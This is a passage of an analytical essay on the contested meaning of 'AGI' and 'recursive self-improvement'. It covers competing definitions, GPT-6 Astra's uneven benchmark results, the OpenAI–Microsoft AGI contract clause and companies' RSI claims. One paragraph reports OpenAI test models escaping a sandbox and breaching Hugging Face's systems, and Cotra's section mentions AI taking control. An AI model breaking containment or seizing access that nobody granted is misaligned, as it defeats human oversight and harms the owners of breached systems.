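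A scale improves on a single milestone mainly because people can measure progress repeatedly, but this one has had no new official score for over a year. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still relied on the original table. Even forecasters who use the scale choose their own thresholds. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) includes a prediction of when a model will score 95, which a model could do while missing half the points for memory storage.

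### The case against any milestone

Measuring AGI on a scale leaves open whether reaching any point on it should prompt a response. In a 2025 post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AGI is not a milestone and that a company's announcement of it should change nothing for businesses, policymakers or safety.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a true milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They expect AI, like electricity and computers, to take decades to spread through the economy, because firms have to redesign products, retrain workers and reorganise around each new technology.

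In their argument about safety, they distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when set a task, from power, which is what it can change in the world. Power depends on the access people give the system. A model that could design a drug has no power to run a clinical trial unless someone gives it that power. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that human control remains feasible at any level of capability, as long as companies and regulators keep control of access.

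They also find a flaw in each common way of defining AGI. Some definitions refer to economic impact, but impact depends on laws and institutions as much as on the model, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. Others refer to humanlike understanding, which nobody knows how to observe. Most refer to benchmark results, but developers can train for benchmarks without making a model useful.

The strongest form of the argument is that calling a model AGI adds no information beyond its test results. If a company announces AGI on a Tuesday, its model can do exactly what it could do on Monday. A hospital still has to check whether the model reads scans correctly, and a security agency still has to check whether it helps people build weapons.

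The claim about power is weaker. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes the July 2026 disclosure that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The models used their own hacking ability to get access nobody had granted them, so capability can produce power, at least when containment is poor. Slow adoption across the economy is also not very reassuring if AI companies adopt their own tools quickly.

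Kapoor and Narayanan concede that recursive self-improvement might be possible and want early-warning systems for it, while noting that AGI could arrive long before or long after it. They therefore argue against using AGI as a tripwire, but their argument does not rule out tripwires tied to particular abilities.

### Why the definitions came apart

In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why the term AGI is no longer as useful as it once was. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the centre. When AGI was far away, the differences between these ideas did no harm, because they all lay in the same direction. She thinks today's best systems are inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions but falling well short of others'. Two people who discuss "when we get AGI" may therefore mean events that are years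 apart.

Uneven progress across abilities, which researchers call jaggedness, makes for wide gaps between the dates when a model meets different definitions of AGI. A hypothetical model has ten abilities, each of which gains 10 points a year, with 100 as the human level. If all ten start at 50, the model reaches human level on one, on most and on all of them in the same year. If one starts at 90 instead, another starts at zero and the other eight stay at 50, the model reaches human level on its first ability after one year, on most after five and on all only after ten, even though each ability improves at the same steady rate as before.

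Toner advises people who expect a sudden change to name the development that would cause it. Her examples are fully automated AI R&D, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly define AGI separately from AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and "Recursive AI", their name for AI capable of full RSI. They say that such systems could come before or after AGI.

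### Lowering, raising and replacing the bar

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, accuses others of moving the goalposts by defining AGI through economic output or profit, by redefining it as whatever current models do, or by writing about it with no definition at all. He restates the definition he gave in May 2023, with the approval of Legg and Ben Goertzel, another early user of the term. It requires flexible, general intelligence at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's.

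People can make AGI easier to claim by keeping the term but accepting a weaker test. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, when AI could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion, and offered this as a test of AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. A narrow system with one lucky product might pass that test.

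Raising the bar means keeping the term "AGI" but requiring more of it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas, now a Google vice president, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. The consultancy Forrester makes this charge against Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, objecting that he helped write the Center for AI Safety definition but now points to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look closer to superintelligence. Marcus made that bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, so he did not invent the tasks to deny credit to a new model. But he has put his name to two standards that could give different answers about whether a system is AGI.

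The DeepMind grid and the percentage score place systems on a scale instead of setting a single bar for AGI. This avoids arguing over whether a system is AGI, but anyone who wants to tie a duty to the scale must still choose the point where it applies.

Some changes fit none of these descriptions because the new definition measures something else. Marcus calls OpenAI's economic definition a retreat because a separate narrow program for every job would satisfy it. Morris and colleagues rank the same definition two levels above Legg's. Both judgements are reasonable, since the economic definition requires higher performance but allows less generality. Marcus's claim that it is a later departure from his 2023 wording is weaker, because OpenAI's charter is five years older. He has a stronger objection to a reported OpenAI and Microsoft definition of AGI as $100 billion in profits, which he notes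 the iPhone would have met long ago.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the lack of a shared meaning for AGI is useful to the people who use the term. Whoever defines AGI also decides when someone can announce its arrival, and such an announcement can move share prices or bring regulation forward. The paper's example is OpenAI, whose chief executive questions the term while the company raises money on the promise of building AGI. Huang also fits this pattern. When he announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used for training, and Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive (Fortune, 2026).

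Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise it. The paper does not treat a stake in the verdict as proof that a claim is false. It examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and finds that only one of five families of definition, the one based on task performance, supports it. A single author did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result illustrates the method more than it establishes a finding.

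One of the paper's criteria is that a new standard should apply to future results, not to results already known. This helps to separate honest revision from goalpost-moving. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, meets this criterion even though it makes a harder test whenever models master the current one, because it said when it launched its latest test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

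### A milestone that is harder to water down

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI risk, replied in Planned Obsolescence to a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She said the model did not meet OpenAI's definition because it could not do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. But she did not think the term "AGI" was worth much argument, because it "practically begs to be watered down".

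Cotra's substitute is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build robots, and eventually invent new technology as materials ran short. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years, and she guessed that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd. She sees this as an advantage of the milestone, because the disagreement is hard to notice when people talk only about AGI.

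The milestone also bears directly on danger, because an AI system that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would destroy itself too. But the milestone would make a poor tripwire. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, nobody knows whether the remaining people are replaceable, and nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question. She adds that AI might take control while it still depends on human labour, so safeguards must come much earlier.

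### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era". He later said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Huang named a definition or a test, and checks Astra's results against tests that researchers have proposed.

Astra's results are very uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3 percent on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu Jiangfeng, 2026) describes as closer to real office work. Reliability is another weak point. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only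 70 minutes at 80 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 percent. In an adapter run, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. The 37-point gap comes from the software around the model, so a verdict on Astra depends on whether that software counts as part of it. Todd sensibly argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that if the necessary software does not exist yet, neither does the AGI. Astra's adapter does exist, which favours the higher score.

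| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality at any level of skill (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | The chatbots of 2023 already did |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | The chatbots of 2023 already did |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Undecided | No agreed list of tasks or pass mark |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Success so far is in closed games with fixed rules |
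| Outperforming people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Low scores on office and professional tasks |
| 100 percent across ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | No published score, and weak long-term learning |
| Human resourcefulness and reliability (Marcus) | Probably not | Reliability falls sharply on longer tasks |
| Self-sufficient AI population (Cotra) | No | People still run the power stations and chip factories |

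The entry on long-term learning is based on Huxiu's report that Astra invents useful notation during a task but cannot build on it in the next one. The entry for Marcus is weaker than it looks, because people also fail more often at long tasks, and a fair comparison would need human failure rates.

His ten-task bet is more exact. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them, in a comment on Astra reposted in the online forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. But progress on such tasks can be quick. In 2023, he had named translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check as one sign of AGI. According to AGI Society, within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about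 the equations of fluid flow, and said that it had used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. OpenAI said that a different, more capable model had generated the proof, so only the formalisation is evidence of Astra's own abilities.

Toner's account suggests that while abilities remain uneven, we should expect disagreement both before and after any particular line is crossed, because a system can meet several serious definitions of AGI and fail several others. Huxiu's article instead takes the conflicting verdicts as evidence that AI has not crossed the threshold, since the argument would otherwise have stopped. At the launch, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the word no longer had any bearing on the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept.

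## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Brockman said that AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had been true for only about four months. For nearly seven years before that, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI were declared, so both companies had a financial stake in what the term meant.

### A licence that ended at AGI

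Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to refocus on building products, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026). The software developer Willison explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would therefore become void if OpenAI achieved AGI.

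In the same announcement, OpenAI described AI progress since 2012 as a "new step function advance" every year, from computer vision to writing text. Anyone who saw progress that way could reasonably have expected AGI to be one more step, and expected both companies to recognise it when it came.

OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) describes this power as a possible source of leverage over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion by then. An earlier version of *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, stated that the board would make the decision and that Microsoft's licences excluded AGI. The current version doesn't mention the board's role in the decision or the exclusion.

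The 2019 contract became public during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document uses almost the same test as OpenAI's Charter, which is whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This test works better as a description of a goal than as a contract term. If a model outperformed people at every desk job but couldn't fix a car, whether it passed would depend on whether physical work counts, and on whether one adds up jobs, hours or wages. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that many researchers dropped physical tasks from their definitions of AGI as robotics fell behind, and later narrowed them further to economically valuable tasks at a computer.

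OpenAI stood to gain from a low bar for declaring AGI, since a declaration would free it to offer its best technology elsewhere, while Microsoft stood to gain from a high one. Even without a declaration, the possibility of one strengthened OpenAI's negotiating position. According to Windows Central, which cites The Wall Street Journal, some Microsoft executives were sceptical of the clause but accepted it because their company was behind in AI.

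### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies contained a much more specific test of AGI. As Willison recounts, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

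This term made commercial sense because OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn. Once OpenAI could pay them the maximum, Microsoft would have much less to lose if its licence ended. The test also made it difficult to declare AGI early. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so reaching the target could take many years.

The profit test was a poor measure of AI capability. A product can earn $100 billion without any general intelligence, as Marcus pointed out with the iPhone. A very capable system might also never earn that much. Suppose OpenAI built a system that could do every job, and a week later a rival released an equally good one for free. Profit is a poor measure of danger too, since a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might earn nothing.

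Even the financial test was not fully exact, because it reportedly concerned the *ability* to generate profits. A system that earned $10 billion in profit a year would need ten years to reach $100 billion. OpenAI could have argued that such a system had the ability in its first year, and Microsoft could have replied that nobody knew whether the profits would last.

Under the clause, declaring AGI before 2030 may also have taken less from Microsoft than people assumed. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports a source's claim that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Both companies were reportedly already considering removing the clause.

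### The 2025 dispute and the expert panel

Even with the profit test in place, Microsoft reportedly feared in 2025 that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Windows Central cites a report in The Information that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI because of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but the case might have taken years.

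A coding agent alone seems unlikely to have met either known test. Programming is only one occupation, and an excellent programmer is not necessarily worth $100 billion. The talk may have been a bargaining move, or the unpublished terms may have given OpenAI more leeway than reported.

The companies settled the matter in October 2025, in a deal in which Microsoft also backed OpenAI's restructuring as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a duty to pursue a stated mission. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. The deal also made such a declaration matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

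Three other terms still depended on AGI, as the table shows. It compares them with the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced the following April.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, before or after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
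| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

With a panel to judge whether AGI had been reached, the companies could keep the concept without agreeing on its boundary, and OpenAI could no longer decide alone. Courts do much the same with "reasonable care", which nobody can define in advance for every case.

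In exchange, both companies accepted a decision they could not easily predict. OpenAI did not announce who would sit on the panel, how the companies would choose its members or what evidence would count. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but did not repeat the definition. The panel might therefore have faced the same conflicting standards that later led to different verdicts on GPT-6 Astra, with revenue and exclusive rights at stake.

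The panel could reject a declaration of AGI that came too early, but the announced terms gave it no power to act if OpenAI declared nothing. That suited Microsoft, which worried about losing its rights too soon. A safety threshold needs the opposite protection, because the greater danger is usually that a company with something to lose will announce too late that it has crossed the threshold.

Another part of the deal avoided the vagueness of "AGI" by setting thresholds on computing power, which both companies can measure during a project. Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to these thresholds. OpenAI said only that the thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

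### Removing the trigger

The panel arrangement lasted six months. Under the amendment of 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, but Directions on Microsoft (2026), The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and Willison concluded that the clause was gone. Brockman's answer in September supports that conclusion.

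The new terms look like a compromise between what would have applied with and without a verified declaration of AGI. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, as it would have after a declaration, but kept its share of revenue, as it would have without one. Each company also gave up a possible advantage. If the panel had verified AGI in 2027, OpenAI could have stopped sharing new revenue three years earlier than it now can. If AGI had taken until 2035, Microsoft could have collected a share for another five years. The new cap, which The Information put at $38 billion according to GeekWire, further limits Microsoft's gains.

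The companies probably had other reasons for the change besides vagueness. In February, Amazon had announced a planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI as part of a deal that Microsoft hinted it might dispute, according to Directions on Microsoft. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and the April amendment allowed this. The companies might have renegotiated exclusivity that spring even if AGI had been perfectly defined. But they did not have to remove AGI from the payment terms to let OpenAI sell through Amazon, and Microsoft stressed "certainty" and "greater predictability" in its announcement.

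They got that predictability, since neither company had to convene a panel or prepare a lawsuit after Brockman's remarks in September. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote in July that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but they had already announced the main change he describes, the end of exclusivity, in April.

The change abandoned the clause's original purpose. In 2019, OpenAI distinguished between technology it would license to pay its bills and AGI, which it would keep outside the deal. Microsoft's licence now covers OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however capable they become. A fixed date has replaced one of the few arrangements that would have made AGI commercially different from an ordinary product. OpenAI's safety thresholds belong to a separate policy and did not depend on the clause.

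### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI also made a promise about AGI that involved no payment. In its 2018 Charter, it said it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

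This resembles an if-then commitment and is well designed in one respect. Its trigger is a forecast, so OpenAI would have to act before the rival succeeded, while its help could still make a difference. The suggested probability and period are also more exact than words like "meaningful" and "significant", which many later safety policies use.

But the forecast depends on how AGI is defined. Several companies built AGI years ago if DeepMind's lowest level counts, but two years might be far too soon to meet Cotra's test of a self-sufficient AI population. OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor was safety-conscious, and the Charter provides no outside panel to check its judgment.

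Gradual progress also makes the words "before we do" hard to apply. If several companies release similar models within months of each other, each may be first by some definition. Brockman's view that AGI has arrived would let OpenAI argue that the promise no longer applies, since a rival can't reach AGI first if OpenAI already has it. If AGI is still ahead, a rival with comparable models might well have better-than-even odds of reaching it within two years, and the promise could apply now.

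OpenAI has not formally changed the text. Willison found the Charter unchanged since at least March 2019, and the promise was still on the company's website in August 2026. The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared versions of OpenAI's restructuring plan. It concluded that the promise would have lapsed by default under one version, but would have survived with the rest of the Charter under another that included requirements from state attorneys general.

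On 26 April 2026, one day before the Microsoft amendment, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which sets out five principles for OpenAI's work. None of them repeats the Charter's promise. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would then continue its own work, whereas under the Charter it would give up its own attempt in order to help a competitor.

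Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. The company does not appear to have said whether the new principles replace the Charter's promise or whether both apply. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

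Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and could threaten to sue, so OpenAI had to keep renegotiating what AGI meant for their contract. No rival has a contract that lets it demand the help promised in OpenAI's Charter, so OpenAI has been able to leave the promise's wording unchanged without deciding what would trigger it.

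## Recursive self-improvement: from a self-rewriting machine to AI-assisted research

On 6 September 2026, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published two articles about recursive self-improvement. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that one of them never spelled out the abbreviation RSI, and suggested that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI". People have broadened the meaning of both terms.

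### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", described the mechanism in an essay from around 2006. In his account, an AI gets better at many tasks, including programming, until it "can rewrite its existing cognitive functions to work even better". The rewritten AI is a better programmer, so it can find improvements that the old one would have missed.

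Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a blog post of 1 December 2008, which the forum post *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises. He based his forecast of a stall or an explosion on a contrast with human history. People invented writing, science and computers, and each invention helped with later ones, but their brains have barely changed in ten thousand years. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would have no such fixed part. He considered this a new kind of feedback loop, so he thought past growth was a poor guide to it.

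Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the loop was already old, since computers had been helping to design better computers for decades and were doing more of the work in each generation. One of them expected the dramatic change to come when humans were no longer involved. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by such comparisons. When a reader suggested that brains had long shaped later brains through sexual selection, he called it an "overeager rush to apply nice labels". So people were arguing about how widely to apply the phrase long before any AI could write much useful software.

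The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the strict sense a mathematical form in 2003. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can change any part of its own code, including the part that looks for changes. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its software and its goal. It then searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to search, and makes the rewrite only if it finds one. If the formal description is accurate, this protects the machine from changes that only look promising. But it also rules out every useful change that the machine cannot prove useful, and such proofs are extremely hard to find for a large program acting in an uncertain world. Yudkowsky accepted the design as genuine recursion, but thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to think.

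Today's leading models fit this picture badly. OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". A model's abilities are spread across a huge set of numbers produced by training, and nobody fully understands how those numbers work together. Its reasoning isn't written in lines of code that it could look up and improve.

The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates "easy" from "hard" RSI. In the easy version, AI systems replace human researchers and train better successors. In the hard version, a model changes its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals. The post argues that only the easy version risks misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, because the hard version creates no successor. This is true only by definition, since the post assumes that the model's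 goals survive the change. A model that started with bad goals would also keep them.

AI companies now generally use RSI in something like the easy sense. Their definitions differ mainly in how much of the research AI has to do before the term applies.

### How the companies' definitions changed

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that existing AI tools would help people build better AI, citing scientists' reports of being two or three times more productive. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said in the same sentence that it was not the same as an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code". Fortune (2025) stressed this distinction. IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* also explained it, but under a headline claiming that Altman had said AI was already rewriting its own code.

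Calling AI-assisted research "larval" RSI implies that it will develop into full RSI, as a larva normally grows into an adult. Altman gave reasons to expect faster research, but these don't show that people will eventually become unnecessary.

Later that year, OpenAI still placed RSI in the future. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published in November, raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down "as we get closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement". OpenAI was also working towards such systems, and *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, describes research into how to develop and deploy them safely. Start-ups were pursuing the idea as well. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported in January that the AI researcher Richard Socher had founded one to "close that loop", and that investors might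 value it at around $4 billion.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model that it called its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training and analyse how the model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. Engineers used it to find bugs in the surrounding software and to adjust the number of chips as traffic rose. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines saying that Codex had "built itself" an overstatement, since other software companies were using AI for similar jobs. A week later, Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quoted the same examples and called them "the early stages".

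OpenAI published its widest definition of RSI on 2 June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal law. The proposal reports "early signs" of RSI, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI", in today's systems. This definition sets no minimum speedup, so a chatbot that saves one engineer ten minutes would satisfy it. But the proposal also calls for companies to evaluate and publish their "progress towards RSI", which makes sense only if RSI hasn't happened yet.

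Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) covered a much narrower definition. In "When AI builds itself", Anthropic uses RSI to mean an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company added that it had not reached that point and that RSI was not inevitable.

OpenAI's wording changed again in September. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote about its "progress toward RSI" and admitted it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI". On the same day, Pachocki described machine intelligence "playing a larger and larger role in its own development process" as the natural result of continued progress. He wants people to remain part of the self-improvement loop, which Anthropic's definition would rule out.

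Three days later, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that fully autonomous RSI was not happening. He defined it as AI systems that "independently drive successive generations of increasingly capable AI". He acknowledged that AI was already speeding up parts of AI research, but wrote that "This is not recursive self-improvement". In June, OpenAI had cited the same kind of acceleration as an early sign of RSI. The two statements are compatible if an early sign of RSI need not itself be RSI, but the June text also reads naturally as a definition of RSI. A law that imposed duties "once RSI occurs" might apply today under the June wording but would not under Lehane's.

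Journalists had to choose between these meanings. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, defined RSI as AI building the next generation "with little human intervention". Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*, required that it happen "without human guidance". *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, reported that companies disagree, and that some count any feedback from AI on model improvement as RSI.

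### Anthropic's figures

Although Anthropic uses "RSI" only for full autonomy, most of the evidence in "When AI builds itself" concerns how much its Claude models help human staff. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

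The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. The baseline is also unclear. Elsewhere in the article, Anthropic gives it as 2021–2025, and the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* gives it as the first quarter of 2023. The baseline matters because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then rose. If output in 2025 averaged twice the old level, an eightfold rise over the 2021–2025 average would be a 9.6-fold rise over 2024.

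The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then an internal model, as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

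More output doesn't always mean faster AI development, either. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface a thousandfold. An engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left much of this kind of cleanup undone. Such cleanup makes the product more reliable but may do little to speed up development of the next model.

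Claude performs best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not imply the same speedup for full-scale training.

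In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom. The agents designed all their own experiments to study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from zero, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 percent, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

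Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, which it considers the main remaining gap. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour. It showed models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the comparisons, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025.

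The 64 percent figure comes from moments that Anthropic deliberately picked because people had done badly. In a second set of 127 moments, where the human's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If both figures are typical of such moments, a model would show better judgment than researchers overall only if the researchers chose badly in more than about two-thirds of their decisions. The judge also knew how the human's step had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it had not come to light. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence than the 64 percent figure alone, because both models were given the same test.

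From all this, Anthropic concludes that AI will probably automate much of AI development while people continue to set directions and judge results. It presents full RSI as a separate scenario that is plausible but less certain. Axios reported that Jack Clark, one of the article's two authors, sees RSI as "the likely next step", but the sentences it quoted say only that AI "could" become capable of it. Headlines and short summaries seem to have left out this distinction more often than full articles.

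### A ladder of automation

The table orders these uses by how much of AI development is done by AI rather than people. Each description appears at the lowest level that would satisfy it.

| Rung | What AI does | What people still do | Descriptions satisfied from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code completion | Suggests short pieces of code | Write, run and check nearly everything | "Larval" RSI (Altman, June 2025); AI development "accelerated by AI" (OpenAI, June 2026) |
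| 2. Coding agents | Write and debug whole files, including training software | Set tasks and review changes | A model "instrumental in creating itself" (OpenAI, February 2026) |
| 3. Delegated tasks | Carries out well-defined research tasks lasting hours or days | Choose the tasks and judge the results | Automated "research intern" (OpenAI, September 2026) |
| 4. Whole projects | Proposes hypotheses and designs experiments | Choose the problem and define success | The experiment on supervising stronger models (Anthropic, April 2026) |
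| 5. Research direction | Chooses research questions | Supervise, approve major steps and supply chips | RSI "with little human intervention" (Kahn, September 2026) |
| 6. Autonomous successor | Designs, trains and checks a better model, which can do the same | Nothing that the process needs | RSI as defined by Anthropic (June 2026), Lehane and Scribner (both September 2026) |

Pachocki's "larger and larger role" describes movement up the ladder without specifying a rung. The strict sense of recursive self-improvement does not fit on the ladder, because Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber were concerned with which part of the machine changes. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* takes this older approach, ordering self-improvement from better hardware and learning to rewritten code and altered goals. A Gödel machine could rewrite itself completely under close human supervision, while a model could train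 a successor alone without changing itself at all.

Autonomy alone is already possible on a small scale, but the top rung also requires a *better* successor. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Conitzer described asking a chatbot to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small one from scratch with no further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several. The result was far weaker than the chatbot, mainly because an ordinary user gets very little computing power.

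AI does more work for each human instruction when it is delegated tasks than when it completes code, but a person still decides what to ask for and whether the result is good enough. *Scientific American*'s *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* lists the human contributions as setting goals, designing experiments and deciding "which changes count as genuine progress". If people no longer set the goals or judged progress, the process would be different in kind.

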